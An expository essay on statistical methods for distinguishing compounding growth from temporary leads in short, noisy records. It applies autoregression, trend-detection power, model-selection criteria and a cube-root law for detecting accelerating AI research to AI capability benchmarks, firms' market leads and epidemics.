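# Telling compounding growth from temporary leads in short, noisy data

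## Compounding, saturation and mean reversion in a short record

A compounding process grows in proportion to its size, or faster, so that gains produce further gains. Savings at compound interest grow this way, and so does an epidemic in its first weeks. A transient lead is a gap over rivals, or over a trend, that later shrinks, like the extra sales of a shop that happened to stock the right toy one December. Over ten or twenty readings, the two can look much the same. Statisticians have several families of methods for telling them apart, but most work best with long records. Only short records are available to settle whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, or whether the economic gains of the firms now ahead are concentrating permanently. In both disputes, waiting for more data leaves less time to act.

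### Three growth curves

One equation yields all three of the standard curves. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper on world population, began with the rule that a population changes at a rate equal to its size N times its productivity a, meaning births minus deaths per head:

dN/dt = a·N

The shape of the growth curve depends on how the growth rate a changes with the population size N. If a stays constant, the population grows exponentially, N(t) = N₀·e^(at), where N₀ is the starting size. Its doubling time, ln 2 / a, is the same at any size. At 7 percent a year, the population doubles in about ten years.

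Suppose instead that crowding lowers a, so that a = k·(1 − N/K). The equation becomes

dN/dt = kN − kN²/K

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives this equation as the standard case of growth that runs into a limit. He reads it as an exponential minus a crowding term that starts very small and later dominates. The solution is the logistic curve, an S shape that starts nearly exponential and levels off at the ceiling K. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, comes at half the ceiling. A population at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at nine tenths of its original percentage rate, so the lower end of the S is easy to mistake for an exponential. Von Foerster and colleagues cited reasonable logistic fits for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes.

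Their own interest lay in the opposite case. People communicate and form coalitions, they argued, so a larger population may cope better with its environment, and a may rise with N. That gives

dN/dt = k·N^r, with r above 1

and the result is hyperbolic growth, so fast that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date t*. When r is 2 the solution is N(t) = 1 / (k·(t* − t)), and each doubling uses up half of the time left. With forty years to go, the first doubling takes twenty years, the next ten, the next five. The three researchers fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Their estimate of r works out at about 2.01, the typical error was 7 percent, and t* fell in late 2026, give or take five and a half years.

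That date has just gone by. The fitted formula gives almost 27 billion people for 2020, but the world has only recently passed 8 billion. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who found the curve fairly accurate until about 1993. It forecast well for three decades and then failed because, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs, it didn't account for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula's close fit to two thousand years of data gave no sign of that change.

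Ord points out that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. The equation dA/dt = A·log A, for example, produces a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially. Comparing only an exponential with a hyperbola leaves out this possibility. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. On this view, some limit outside the hyperbolic equation must take over before t*.

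### Logarithms, and how to measure a lead

Researchers usually study growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The logarithm of an exponential is ln N₀ + at, a straight line whose slope is the growth rate a. A logistic curve bends downward on this scale and a hyperbola bends upward, so a bend distinguishes them from an exponential. The log scale also evens out proportional errors. If measurements are typically off by 10 percent, the error is a hundred times larger at 1,000 than at 10 in the original units, but the same size in logs.

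The applied mathematician Cook explains in *Trying to fit exponential data* that taking logarithms turns the fit into ordinary linear regression, but uncertainty that widens steadily along the fitted line widens exponentially once the forecaster converts back to the original scale. For example, an error of 0.7 in the natural log becomes a factor of two in the original quantity.

A log scale also treats equal ratios as equal steps, which may be wrong for the quantity of interest. METR, a research non-profit, rates AI models by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. So log time horizon can rise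 in a straight line while the underlying ability follows some other path.

The natural measure of the gap between two rivals is the logarithm of their ratio, ln(leader/follower). Suppose two firms have sales of 200 and 100, and both grow 10 percent a year. After ten years they sell 519 and 259. The gap has grown from 100 to 259, but the log ratio is still 0.69 because neither firm has gained on the other. The log ratio changes each year by exactly the difference between the two growth rates (in logs), so it rises only when the leader's advantage is widening. When the growth rates are equal, dividing the log ratio by the shared rate (also in logs) gives the follower's lag in years. Here the smaller firm reaches any given level of sales about 7.3 years after the larger.

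That conversion holds only while growth is exponential. If two rivals follow the same hyperbolic curve six months apart, the ratio between them is 1.1 five years before t* and 2 six months before it. Ord expects something similar if AI systems come to do the work of improving AI, so that a rival only a few months behind would fall further and further back in capability.

### Leads that fade, stay or grow

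The simplest model of what happens to a gap is the first-order autoregression:

x(t) = φ·x(t−1) + noise

Here x(t) is this period's deviation from a normal level, for example a firm's log ratio to its main rival minus the usual value of that ratio. The persistence coefficient φ is the share of the deviation that carries into the next period, and the noise is the new shock.

When φ is between 0 and 1, deviations fade. With φ at 0.8 and no new shocks, a lead of 10 shrinks to 8, then 6.4, then about 5.1. This is mean reversion, the tendency of a series to return to a stable level after a disturbance. The half-life, the time a deviation takes to shrink by half, is ln 0.5 / ln φ periods, or about 3.1 periods in this example.

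When φ equals 1, the series wanders instead of reverting to a mean. Each shock has a permanent effect, so a lead gained by luck lasts until later shocks cancel it.

When φ is above 1, the deviation compounds. With φ at 1.1, a lead of 10 grows to 11, 12.1 and 13.3 over the next three periods, and doubles about every seven periods. An exponential sampled at regular intervals follows this equation exactly, with no noise and φ equal to e^a.

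Values of φ close to 1 are hard to tell apart in a short record. After twenty periods, a deviation of 10 shrinks to 8.2 if φ is 0.99 and grows to 12.2 if φ is 1.01, and ordinary noise can easily hide that difference.

A steadily widening log ratio is also weaker evidence of compounding than it looks. If one firm grows 2 percentage points faster than another every year, perhaps because it is in a richer market, their log ratio rises by the same amount each year, which corresponds to a φ of 1 plus a constant drift. The log ratio has a φ above 1 only if a larger lead increases the leader's growth advantage, so that the ratio widens faster as the lead grows.

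### Three questions that people run together

*Will growth in a single series level off?* The number of pupils who have heard a rumour in a school of 800 may double every hour all morning, but growth slows by the afternoon because few pupils are left who haven't heard it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running log of results, METR rejects a logistic fit for time horizons because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that with only the left side of the curve to fit, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

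*Has the growth rate changed?* A growth rate can change even when there is no ceiling. If a bank raises its interest rate from 2 to 4 percent, a saver's balance plotted on a log scale gets steeper from that date. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found this kind of speed-up in three of four capability measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

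Judging whether a gap will close requires two series, or one series and a norm. A girl who has her growth spurt at eleven may be much taller than a classmate for two years and end up the same height. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as almost closed after a year of rapid gains.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two. For example, AI progress sped up while the gap between the two countries' models shrank. A market can also stop growing while its largest firm keeps extending its lead.

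### Two kinds of noise

A reading can differ from the trend for two reasons. Measurement noise is error in the reading, as when a bathroom scale shows 71 kilos for someone who weighs 70. Process noise is a real disturbance, such as a kilo that person gains over a holiday. The scale's error doesn't affect the next weighing, but all of the holiday kilo, or some share φ of it, will remain. The autoregression's noise term is process noise, and measurement noise needs a second equation, y(t) = x(t) + error, where y is the reading.

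An analyst who ignores the second equation will underestimate φ. A reading that is high by luck tends to be followed by a lower one, so measurement noise looks like mean reversion. Suppose the true φ is 0.9 and the measurement error has a quarter of the variance of the true deviations. The correlation between consecutive readings is then 0.72. Using that as φ gives a half-life of 2.1 periods instead of the true 6.6, which makes a lasting lead look temporary.

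Measurements of AI time horizons are very noisy. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the confidence intervals often stretch a factor of two in each direction. Some of the noise comes from uncertainty about how long tasks take people. Where METR has timed people on a task, 80 percent of individual attempts fall within about three times the task's true length, and where it relies on estimates the range is about four times. The choice of tasks adds more noise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours on the full set and 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks.

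Some of these errors are common to many readings because every model faces the same tasks, so adding models won't average them out. Others mainly affect the newest readings. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent and changed earlier ones less. An error like that distorts the upper end of the curve, where a reader would look for acceleration.

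### Why the records are short

AI companies release a few important models a year. The METR record that Nguyen and Fithian analysed contains 26 AI models and 228 tasks and ends in May 2026. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation and skips some releases for lack of capacity. Its task set is also becoming too easy for the models, so METR calls any reading above 16 hours unreliable. When testers replace such a benchmark, they must either rescore the old models or start a new, shorter series.

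Listed companies publish accounts once a quarter, so five years give only twenty readings. Statistical offices keep revising national economic figures long after first publishing them.

Analysts often shorten the AI record further by counting only models that beat every earlier one, as Epoch AI does in one of its ways of preparing the data. This keeps weak releases from obscuring the frontier, but a series of records can never fall, so it cannot show a leader slipping back. A model that scores high by luck can also keep a better successor out of the series if the successor's score isn't lucky too. Epoch AI checked its results against all the main numbered releases from three companies and against daily series, and its broad conclusions held. The daily series add many values but no new measurements, because they only fill in the days between releases.

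### How to judge a method

Most of the methods for short records rest on the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if a given model, with given parameter values, were true. Say an AI attempts a task eight times, METR's usual number in its March 2026 analysis, and passes six. If its real chance of success is 75 percent, the probability of that exact run of results is 0.011. If its chance is 50 percent, the probability is 0.004, so the results are almost three times as probable under the first value. METR estimates time horizons on the same principle, by searching for the values that make all of a model's recorded passes and failures most probable. Analysts can also use the likelihood to compare an exponential curve with a logistic one.

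Judging a method that watches for change takes three further measures, and a crude rule shows how they trade off against each other. One is the false alarm rate, which is how often a method signals a change when none has happened. Suppose an analyst knows the old trend exactly, the errors are independent, and the rule signals a speed-up whenever three readings in a row lie above the trend. With no change, each reading has an even chance of landing above the trend, so any given three will all do so one time in eight. But over ten readings, the chance of at least one such run is 51 percent.

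If growth really speeds up, so that each reading has an 80 percent chance of landing above the old line, this rule has a 72 percent chance of detecting the change within five readings. That probability of detecting a real change is called power. Requiring four readings in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm over ten readings to 25 percent, but it also cuts the power within five readings to 49 percent. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, but its power was low because the record held only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break with any confidence.

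Detection delay is the time between a change and the signal that detects it. The first rule needs at least three readings after the change, and the stricter one needs at least four, unless a reading just before the change happens to count toward the run. With quarterly accounts, four readings take a year.

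## How much a short record can show

Counting the readings above a trend ignores how far above it they are, so a better rule would also use the distances. But noise limits even the best rule, and the limit is easy to calculate for a short record.

### Slope and curvature

Suppose an analyst has n readings at equal intervals on a log scale, and that each one misses the true value by an independent error with standard deviation σ. If growth is steady, the points scatter around a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest total of squared misses. The slope it finds has a standard error, which is the typical size of its own miss. *chi^2 and Linear Fits* gives the rule: the variance of the slope equals σ² divided by n times the variance of the reading times. For readings at times 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, the variance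 of the times is (n² − 1)/12, so

standard error of the slope = σ·√(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

Adding readings to the end of a record averages out noise and lengthens the fitted line, so an error at one end tilts it less. Going from 10 readings to 20 at the same interval cuts the standard error of the slope by a factor of 2.8. Taking 20 readings in the time that 10 used to take cuts it by a factor of only about 1.3.

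A speed-up appears as a bend in the line. To measure it, the analyst adds a term c·t² to the fit, which makes the growth rate rise by 2c every period. The standard error of c is

σ·√(180 / (n(n² − 1)(n² − 4)))

Particle physicists need the same two formulas. *An extension of the Gluckstern formulas for multiple scattering* (Drasal and Riegler, 2018) derives them for a particle crossing equally spaced detector layers. The slope of the particle's track gives its direction, and the track's bend in a magnetic field gives its momentum.

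With σ at 0.10, or errors of about 10 percent, the formulas give these standard errors:

| Readings | Slope (growth rate per period) | Curvature c | Change in growth rate, first reading to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.214 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.0044 | 0.078 |
| 20 | 0.0039 | 0.00075 | 0.029 |
| 40 | 0.0014 | 0.00013 | 0.010 |

The standard errors for the curvature c are numerically smaller than those for the slope, but the two are in different units. The last column converts c into the change in the growth rate over the whole record, 2c·(n − 1), which has the same units as the slope. The standard error of that change is about seven times that of the growth rate itself.

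A straight line can fit most of a curve. Over ten readings, a line with a free level and slope accounts for about 98 percent of the sum of squares of t². Only the remaining 2 percent can show that growth is speeding up.

For example, suppose a quantity doubles every 18 months at first, and its growth rate climbs steadily until, at the tenth quarterly reading, the quantity doubles every nine months. The noise is 0.20. The analyst estimates an average growth rate of about 0.173 a quarter with a standard error of 0.022, so the quantity is clearly growing. The growth rate rises by 0.116, but the estimate of that rise has a standard error of 0.157, so the analyst can't tell that the growth rate has doubled.

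In *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (1998), a study of environmental records such as ozone, Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues count a trend as real when the estimate is more than two standard errors from zero. The true trend must be about 3.3 standard errors in size to have a 90 percent chance of passing that test. By this standard, establishing growth in the example takes seven readings, and establishing the speed-up takes nineteen. By then four and a half years have passed, the quantity is 64 times its starting size, and it is doubling every six months.

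Analysts often most want to know the growth rate at the end of the record. When the fit allows for a bend, this rate is much less certain than the average growth rate over the record. With ten readings, its standard error is 3.7 times as large, and by Drasal and Riegler's formulas, the ratio is close to four for long records.

### Two paths known in advance

Deciding whether a lead will last can be easier than measuring a bend if the analyst has only two possibilities to choose between and knows exactly what each would look like. Suppose a firm leads its rival by 0.20 in the natural log of sales, or about 22 percent, and this log lead either grows or shrinks by 5 percent a quarter. After eight quarters, the log lead would be 0.295 if it grew and 0.133 if it shrank, which means sales 34 percent or 14 percent above the rival's.

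The best test compares the likelihood of the readings under the two paths. With normally distributed noise, that comparison reduces to a single score, a weighted sum of the readings in which each quarter's weight is the gap between the paths in that quarter. The score has a bell-shaped distribution under either path, with the same spread, and the centres of the two bells lie d standard deviations apart:

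d = √(sum of the squared gaps) / σ

The analyst puts the cut-off halfway between the centres and goes wrong only if noise moves the score more than d/2 towards the wrong centre. Each kind of mistake therefore has probability Φ(−d/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. No other method can make both kinds of mistake less often.

The gap between the paths is 0.02 after one quarter and 0.163 after eight. The eight squared gaps add up to 0.0834, whose square root is 0.289. Dividing that by the noise of 0.10 gives a d of 2.89 and an error rate of 7.4 percent. Doubling the noise halves d and raises the error rate to 23.5 percent.

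| Quarters | Error rate, noise 0.10 | Error rate, noise 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 39% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 23.5% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 9.5% |

At the higher noise level, a year of data lowers the error rate by only 11 percentage points from the 50 percent expected from guessing. The last two of eight quarters supply 56 percent of the total evidence, because the paths have had time to separate. An analyst who wants an error rate below 10 percent at the higher noise level must wait three years, by which time a growing lead will have reached 43 percent.

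### What the analyst has to estimate

The two-path calculation assumes the analyst knows the noise level, the usual gap between the firms and the two possible rates, and that errors are independent from quarter to quarter. In practice the analyst has to infer some or all of this from the same few readings.

Suppose the firm normally sells somewhat more than its rival, perhaps because it has more shops, and the analyst doesn't know how much more. The 0.20 lead is then added to an unknown usual gap, so the analyst can judge only by the shape of the path over the eight readings. This raises the error rate at noise 0.10 from 7.4 percent to 25 percent.

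The error rate also depends on how fast the lead grows or shrinks. If the log lead changes by 1 percent a quarter instead of 5, the error rate after eight quarters is 39 percent, even with everything else known. An analyst who doesn't know how fast the lead is changing has to allow for slow paths as well as fast ones.

The noise level, σ, also affects what a short record can show. Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, showed ecologists how to calculate their chance of detecting a change in abundance from the number of samples, their variability and the rate of change. That analysis used the normal distribution, which is appropriate when σ is already known. If σ has to be estimated from the scatter around the fitted line, the slope must be further from zero to count as a trend. For a 5 percent false alarm rate, it must be 3.2 standard errors from zero with five readings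 and 2.3 with ten, compared with 2.0 when σ is known.

Errors that carry over from one reading to the next make trends harder to detect than independent errors do, because a run of high readings looks like a trend. In the two-path example, if half of each error persists into the next quarter (a φ of 0.5 for the noise), the error rate rises from 7.4 to 16 percent. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that detecting a trend of 5 percent a decade in monthly data with noise of 10 percent takes 16.3 years if the errors are independent and 23.4 years if φ is 0.5.

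Under their formula, halving the noise shortens the record needed to detect a trend by only 37 percent. The standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the record's length to the power 3/2, so the length needed is proportional to the noise to the power 2/3. Smaller trends take longer to detect by the same rule. With independent errors, a trend of 1 percent a decade takes 47.8 years.

Even these waiting times are rough when φ is an estimate. For an ozone record from Tateno in Japan, the formula gives a wait of about 14 years. If φ were estimated from two years of monthly data, the 95 percent interval for that wait would run from 9 to 20 years. A sudden shift in level, from a new instrument or a volcanic eruption for example, may lengthen the wait by half or more. A new version of an AI benchmark could do the same to a capability record if nobody rescored the old models.

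### Ideas that speed up later ideas

So far the readings have come at fixed intervals, but research produces improvements at irregular times, and the waits between them are also evidence of whether progress is speeding up. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask how many improvements an observer must see to tell accelerating AI research from steady progress.

In their model, each new idea multiplies an AI system's software capability, A, by 1 + h. If h is 1, every idea doubles capability. The wait for the next idea is random, with an exponential distribution, the standard model for events that are equally likely to happen at any moment. Ideas arrive at an average rate proportional to A^ε, where ε measures how strongly capability feeds back into research. Li and colleagues call this a Good process, after I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that machines able to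 design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

If ε is zero, better AI does nothing for the speed of research. Ideas keep arriving at the same average rate and capability grows exponentially. If ε is positive, every idea raises the rate of arrival by a factor e^ℓ, where

ℓ = ε·ln(1 + h)

The researchers set ε to 0.39, an illustrative value from a working paper on automated AI research. If each idea doubles capability, ℓ is 0.27 and each average wait is 24 percent shorter than the one before. The first three waits average 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. The averages form an infinite geometric series that sums to 19 months, which is the expected time in the model until capability becomes infinite.

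Whether the explosion comes depends only on whether ε is above zero, but chance affects when it comes. If each idea brings a doubling, there is a 90 percent probability that the explosion happens between 9.7 and 31.9 months after the start. If each idea adds just 1 percent, the range narrows to 15.5 to 17.9 months, because the random variation in many short waits averages out.

### The cube-root law

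The observer in this model watches the first n waits and then decides once. Either ideas have arrived at a constant average rate, or the rate has risen by the factor e^ℓ with each idea since the beginning. The observer knows the starting rate and the exact size of ℓ, and wants both kinds of mistake to have a probability of at most α. Li and colleagues prove that for small ℓ the number of ideas needed approaches

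n* ≈ (12z²)^(1/3)·ℓ^(−2/3)

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. At an α of 5 percent, z is 1.645 and the formula becomes n* ≈ 3.19·ℓ^(−2/3).

The calculation for a firm's lead gives the same result. A single exponential wait gives an estimate of the log arrival rate with a noise of roughly 1, so one wait is often several times longer or shorter than average. After k ideas, the log rate is kℓ higher on the accelerating path than on the steady one. The squared gaps are therefore 0, ℓ², 4ℓ², 9ℓ² and so on, which add up to about ℓ²n³/3 over n waits. The sum grows as n³ because each new idea adds another reading, taken where the paths are further apart. Taking the square root gives d = ℓ·√(n³/3). Setting the error rate Φ(−d/2) equal to α requires d/2 = z, and solving for n gives the cube-root law.

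The law makes weak feedback less hopeless to detect than it might seem, since halving ℓ raises the number of ideas needed by only 59 percent. But what matters to anyone who has to respond is the time left after the last of those ideas arrives. Li and colleagues calculated exact thresholds for ideas of four sizes, with α at 5 percent and ε at 0.39:

| Effect of each idea on capability | Ideas needed | Capability by then | Expected months elapsed | Expected months left (5–95% range) | Share of expected duration left |
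|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% gain | 130 | 3.6 times the start | 6.6 | 10.1 (9.4–10.8) | 60% |
| 10% gain | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 | 5.6 (4.4–6.9) | 33% |
| Doubling | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 | 1.7 (0.85–2.8) | 9% |
| Tenfold gain | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 | 0.28 (0.08–0.64) | 1% |

If progress consists of many small ideas, an ideal observer can recognise the acceleration while more than half of the expected time remains. But if each idea doubles capability, the observer needs nine ideas to recognise the acceleration. By then, ideas are arriving about eleven times as fast as at the start, and only about 9 percent of the expected time remains. For steps this large, the approximate formula slightly underestimates the number of ideas needed, giving between seven and eight.

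As more ideas arrive, the date of the explosion stays just as hard to predict relative to the time left. Even when the observer knows all the parameters, the time remaining after any idea has the same distribution as the original total, on a shorter scale. With doubling ideas, its standard deviation is always 37 percent of its mean.

### What the ideal observer has that a real one lacks

The table assumes that the observer knows the baseline, the rate at which ideas arrived before any feedback. Without that knowledge, a constant high rate can look like part of the acceleration. Li and colleagues calculate, though they have not proved, that an observer who must also estimate the baseline needs about 1.59 times as many ideas. If that ratio held for doubling ideas, the number needed would rise from nine to about fourteen, and only 2 percent of the expected duration would be left.

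The observer also fixes the number of ideas in advance and makes a single decision. The 5 percent error rate does not hold if the observer repeats the test after every idea and raises the alarm at the first positive result, because repeated tests add false alarms. In the model, the acceleration starts with the first idea, but a real speed-up could begin at any point in the record. Li and colleagues leave both problems open.

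Even with a known baseline and a single decision, no fixed number of ideas is enough to detect an acceleration that may be arbitrarily weak. For any number of ideas n, some value of ℓ is so small that the waits look almost exactly as they would under steady progress. A test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would then detect the acceleration barely more than 5 percent of the time. So the observer has to choose the weakest acceleration worth detecting before estimating how long detection will take.

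Nobody outside the model sees individual ideas arrive, either. Li and colleagues give the example of the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, which were grouped into 372 families of related results. An observer could count 722 ideas, 372 or some other number, and the size of an idea determines how much warning the model gives. A less detailed record, such as a list of model releases, can't improve on the full record of arrivals, though a real observer might have other kinds of evidence.

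The months left in the table also run to the date when capability becomes infinite in the model, and real capability need not approach infinity. Li and colleagues show that in a version of the model without randomness, any fixed delay between finding an idea and using it prevents capability from becoming infinite at any finite date, however strong the feedback. With a delay of three months and the same ε, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so capability still grows faster than any exponential.

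Ord argues that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, in which the measure becomes infinite at a finite date, unless the analyst can justify strong assumptions about the form of the curve. Suppose some measure of intelligence grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), which stays finite at every date. On a log scale this is a curve with c equal to 0.05, and at a noise of 0.10 seven monthly readings would usually be enough to detect the bend. The analyst would be right to report acceleration but could not conclude that an explosion was coming, because that depends on how the rate of progress responds to capability at every higher level, including levels that no system has reached yet. Ord would still treat a rate of progress that rises more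 than proportionally with capability as some evidence for an explosion. He would also look at whether that response is getting stronger, and at how far developers can shorten the time it takes for one improvement to help produce the next.

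## Choosing between exponential, S-shaped and hyperbolic curves

Ord's warning about explosions also applies to slowdowns. Forecasts of both depend on the form of the curve, and a short record may fit several forms about equally well. Analysts usually fit each candidate curve and score the fits, but the scores are informative only to the extent that the curves differ over the range of the data.

### Why early readings don't fix the ceiling

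The standard logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), has a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at x = 0. Up to that point, the exponential 0.51·e^(0.69x) stays within about 0.017 of the logistic curve, or less than 2 percent of the ceiling.

| x | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.032 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.128 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.256 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 8.06 |

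If the readings stop at x = 0 and have errors of a few hundredths, an analyst can't tell which curve produced them, even though one curve is eight times as high as the other at x = 4.

Proportional errors, which call for a log scale, make the choice somewhat easier but still leave it hard. Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve and doubles with each reading at first. The analyst has ten readings, knows exactly how sharp a bend to look for, and must estimate only the starting level and the growth rate. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the power to detect the slowdown depends on how close the last reading is to the ceiling:

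| Last reading, as a share of the ceiling | Power, noise 0.10 | Power, noise 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 6% |
| 25% | 37% | 13% |
| 50% (inflection point) | 96% | 46% |
| 75% | almost 100% | 92% |

When growth has reached only a tenth of its ceiling, an analyst detects the slowdown barely more often than the false-alarm rate. Measuring the ceiling is harder than detecting the slowdown. Even at the inflection point, with noise of 0.10, the 95 percent range for the ceiling runs from about 0.6 to 1.7 times the true value.

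Even this assumes that the curve is logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) replaces the crowding term 1 − N/K with a general damping function, which equals 1 while N is small and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In one example, the function stays at exactly 1 until N reaches half the ceiling, so growth up to that level is purely exponential. Curves with ceilings of 2 and 5 therefore coincide until N reaches 1, and even infinitely many perfect readings up to that point can't separate them. Three perfect readings would determine a logistic curve completely, but only because the analyst has assumed the shape of the damping. Sandberg and colleagues call the result spurious certainty.

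The assumption that early data carry information about an S-shaped curve's inflection point and ceiling could fail for the spread of a new technology. The first buyers are enthusiasts, but the inflection point and ceiling depend on people who have not yet bought anything. If these later buyers behave differently, early sales carry no information about either.

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an outbreak of a contagious disease and fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative cases at successive dates. The true inflection came at around t = 20. Until then, each fit placed the inflection close to the forecast date, implying that the slowdown was just about to start. They also mapped the fitting error for every combination of ceiling and inflection date. At first, a vast range of combinations fitted equally well. Later the good fits formed a long, narrow band, and they converged on a single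 point only once there was enough data.

Some real forecasts have put the peak too early or the final total too low. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Although the amount of oil is finite, forecasters since then have repeatedly predicted that world production would soon peak, and it has kept rising. A July 2020 paper predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

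### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemics are a good test because cases are counted daily and the mechanism is well understood. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled the spread of COVID-19 in Spain with an extra group for people in lockdown. They fitted the model to official counts from 1 to 29 March 2020, when cases were still rising but the curve had begun to bend. The fit was good, yet the 95 percent range for the following weeks included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. The model gave a 26 percent probability that the epidemic would peak under the measures then in force, and the peak came around 18 April.

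The low figure wasn't necessarily a mistake. Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, and Castro and colleagues think this may have helped bring about the peak. A curve fitted to the earlier counts could not have reflected the closure's effect.

Their model also shows that a bend need not lead to a ceiling. Lockdown moves the epidemic from one exponential to a slower one, and the log curve bends during the transition whether or not growth eventually stops. With the typical parameter values for Spain, cases double every 1.7 days before lockdown and eventually every 31 days after it. An analyst who fitted a logistic curve during the transition would estimate a ceiling that doesn't exist.

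Castro and colleagues then generated noise-free data from those parameter values, under which lockdown fails to control the epidemic, and fitted the model to the growth phase alone. The forecasts still ranged widely, and the fit gave a 3 percent chance that the epidemic was under control. Adding more days of data did not always make the forecasts more precise.

Turning points are much easier to recognise once they have passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of the 2003 SARS epidemic in Toronto, found that fitting curves to the case counts could have revealed three turning points 10, 5 and 7 days after they occurred. The estimated ceiling on total cases took about as long to settle. It was 223 with data up to 25 May, a day after the last turning point, rose to 271 with four more days of data, and had settled at 249 by 6 June. A week's delay is short for an outbreak with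 daily counts, but in a series with four readings a year, collecting a similar number of readings would take about two years.

### What AIC, its correction and BIC penalise

An exponential has two parameters, a level and a growth rate. A logistic curve has a third, a ceiling, and becomes an exponential as that ceiling goes to infinity, so it can never fit worse than the exponential when both are fitted on the same scale. The extra parameter also lets it fit some of the noise. Selection criteria are meant to correct for this by adding a penalty for each parameter.

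The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed in the 1970s, starts from the likelihood. With normally distributed errors it reduces to

AIC = n·ln(S/n) + 2p

where n is the number of readings, S is the sum of squared misses, and p is the number of estimated parameters, including the noise level. The curve with the lowest score wins, and a lead of 2 points corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. On a log scale, p is 3 for an exponential and 4 for a logistic curve. It is also 4 for a hyperbola whose exponent the analyst has to estimate.

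AIC estimates how well a fitted curve would predict a fresh set of readings taken at the same dates. The derivation assumes a long record, and with few readings the penalty is too small. The small-sample version, AICc, adds a term that grows quickly as p approaches n:

AICc = AIC + 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1)

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a different purpose. It approximates how probable each curve is after the data, if all were equally probable beforehand, and its penalty rises with the length of the record:

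BIC = n·ln(S/n) + p·ln n

To see how the three behave on short records, take a series that really is exponential and compare a straight line on the log scale with a line that may also bend, as in the term c·t². The false alarm rate is how often each criterion picks the bent line:

| Criterion | Penalty for the bend, 10 readings | False alarm rate, 10 readings | Penalty, 20 readings | False alarm rate, 20 readings |
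|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.0 | 25% | 2.0 | 20% |
| AICc | 6.0 | 5% | 3.2 | 11% |
| BIC | 2.3 | 22% | 3.0 | 12% |

With ten readings, AIC and BIC detect a bend more than a fifth of the time when there is none. BIC is strict only on long records, where its false alarm rate falls towards zero while AIC's settles at about 16 percent. Testing more curves makes it more likely that noise will lead to the wrong choice, which matters for comparisons such as Epoch AI's, which covered eight.

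AICc avoids most of the false alarms but also misses most real bends. In the earlier example, where a quantity's growth rate doubled over ten quarterly readings with noise of 0.20, AICc would choose the bent line about 10 percent of the time. AIC would choose it 36 percent of the time, but it also chooses it 25 percent of the time when the growth rate has not changed.

A forecaster who keeps only the best-fitting curve loses the information that other curves fit almost as well. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, which modelled the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, chose its growth curves by lowest AIC but then re-estimated the final size of each outbreak using data up to successive cutoff dates. Comparing those estimates shows how much the forecast depends on the cutoff date.

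### Testing forecasts as the record grows

Expanding-window cross-validation tests how well each curve forecasts. The analyst fits each curve to the first five readings, for example, forecasts the sixth and records the error, then adds the sixth reading, refits and forecasts the seventh, continuing to the last reading. The analyst then chooses the curve with the smallest mean squared error. Ordinary cross-validation leaves out readings at random and uses later readings to help predict earlier ones, so it mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps.

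The expanding window has no explicit penalty for flexibility. A flexible curve scores worse because its forecasts swing with the noise. If growth is steady, the typical error in forecasting the tenth reading from the first nine is 1.24σ for a straight line and 1.62σ for a line that may bend. For the sixth reading, forecast from the first five, the errors are 1.45σ and 2.37σ.

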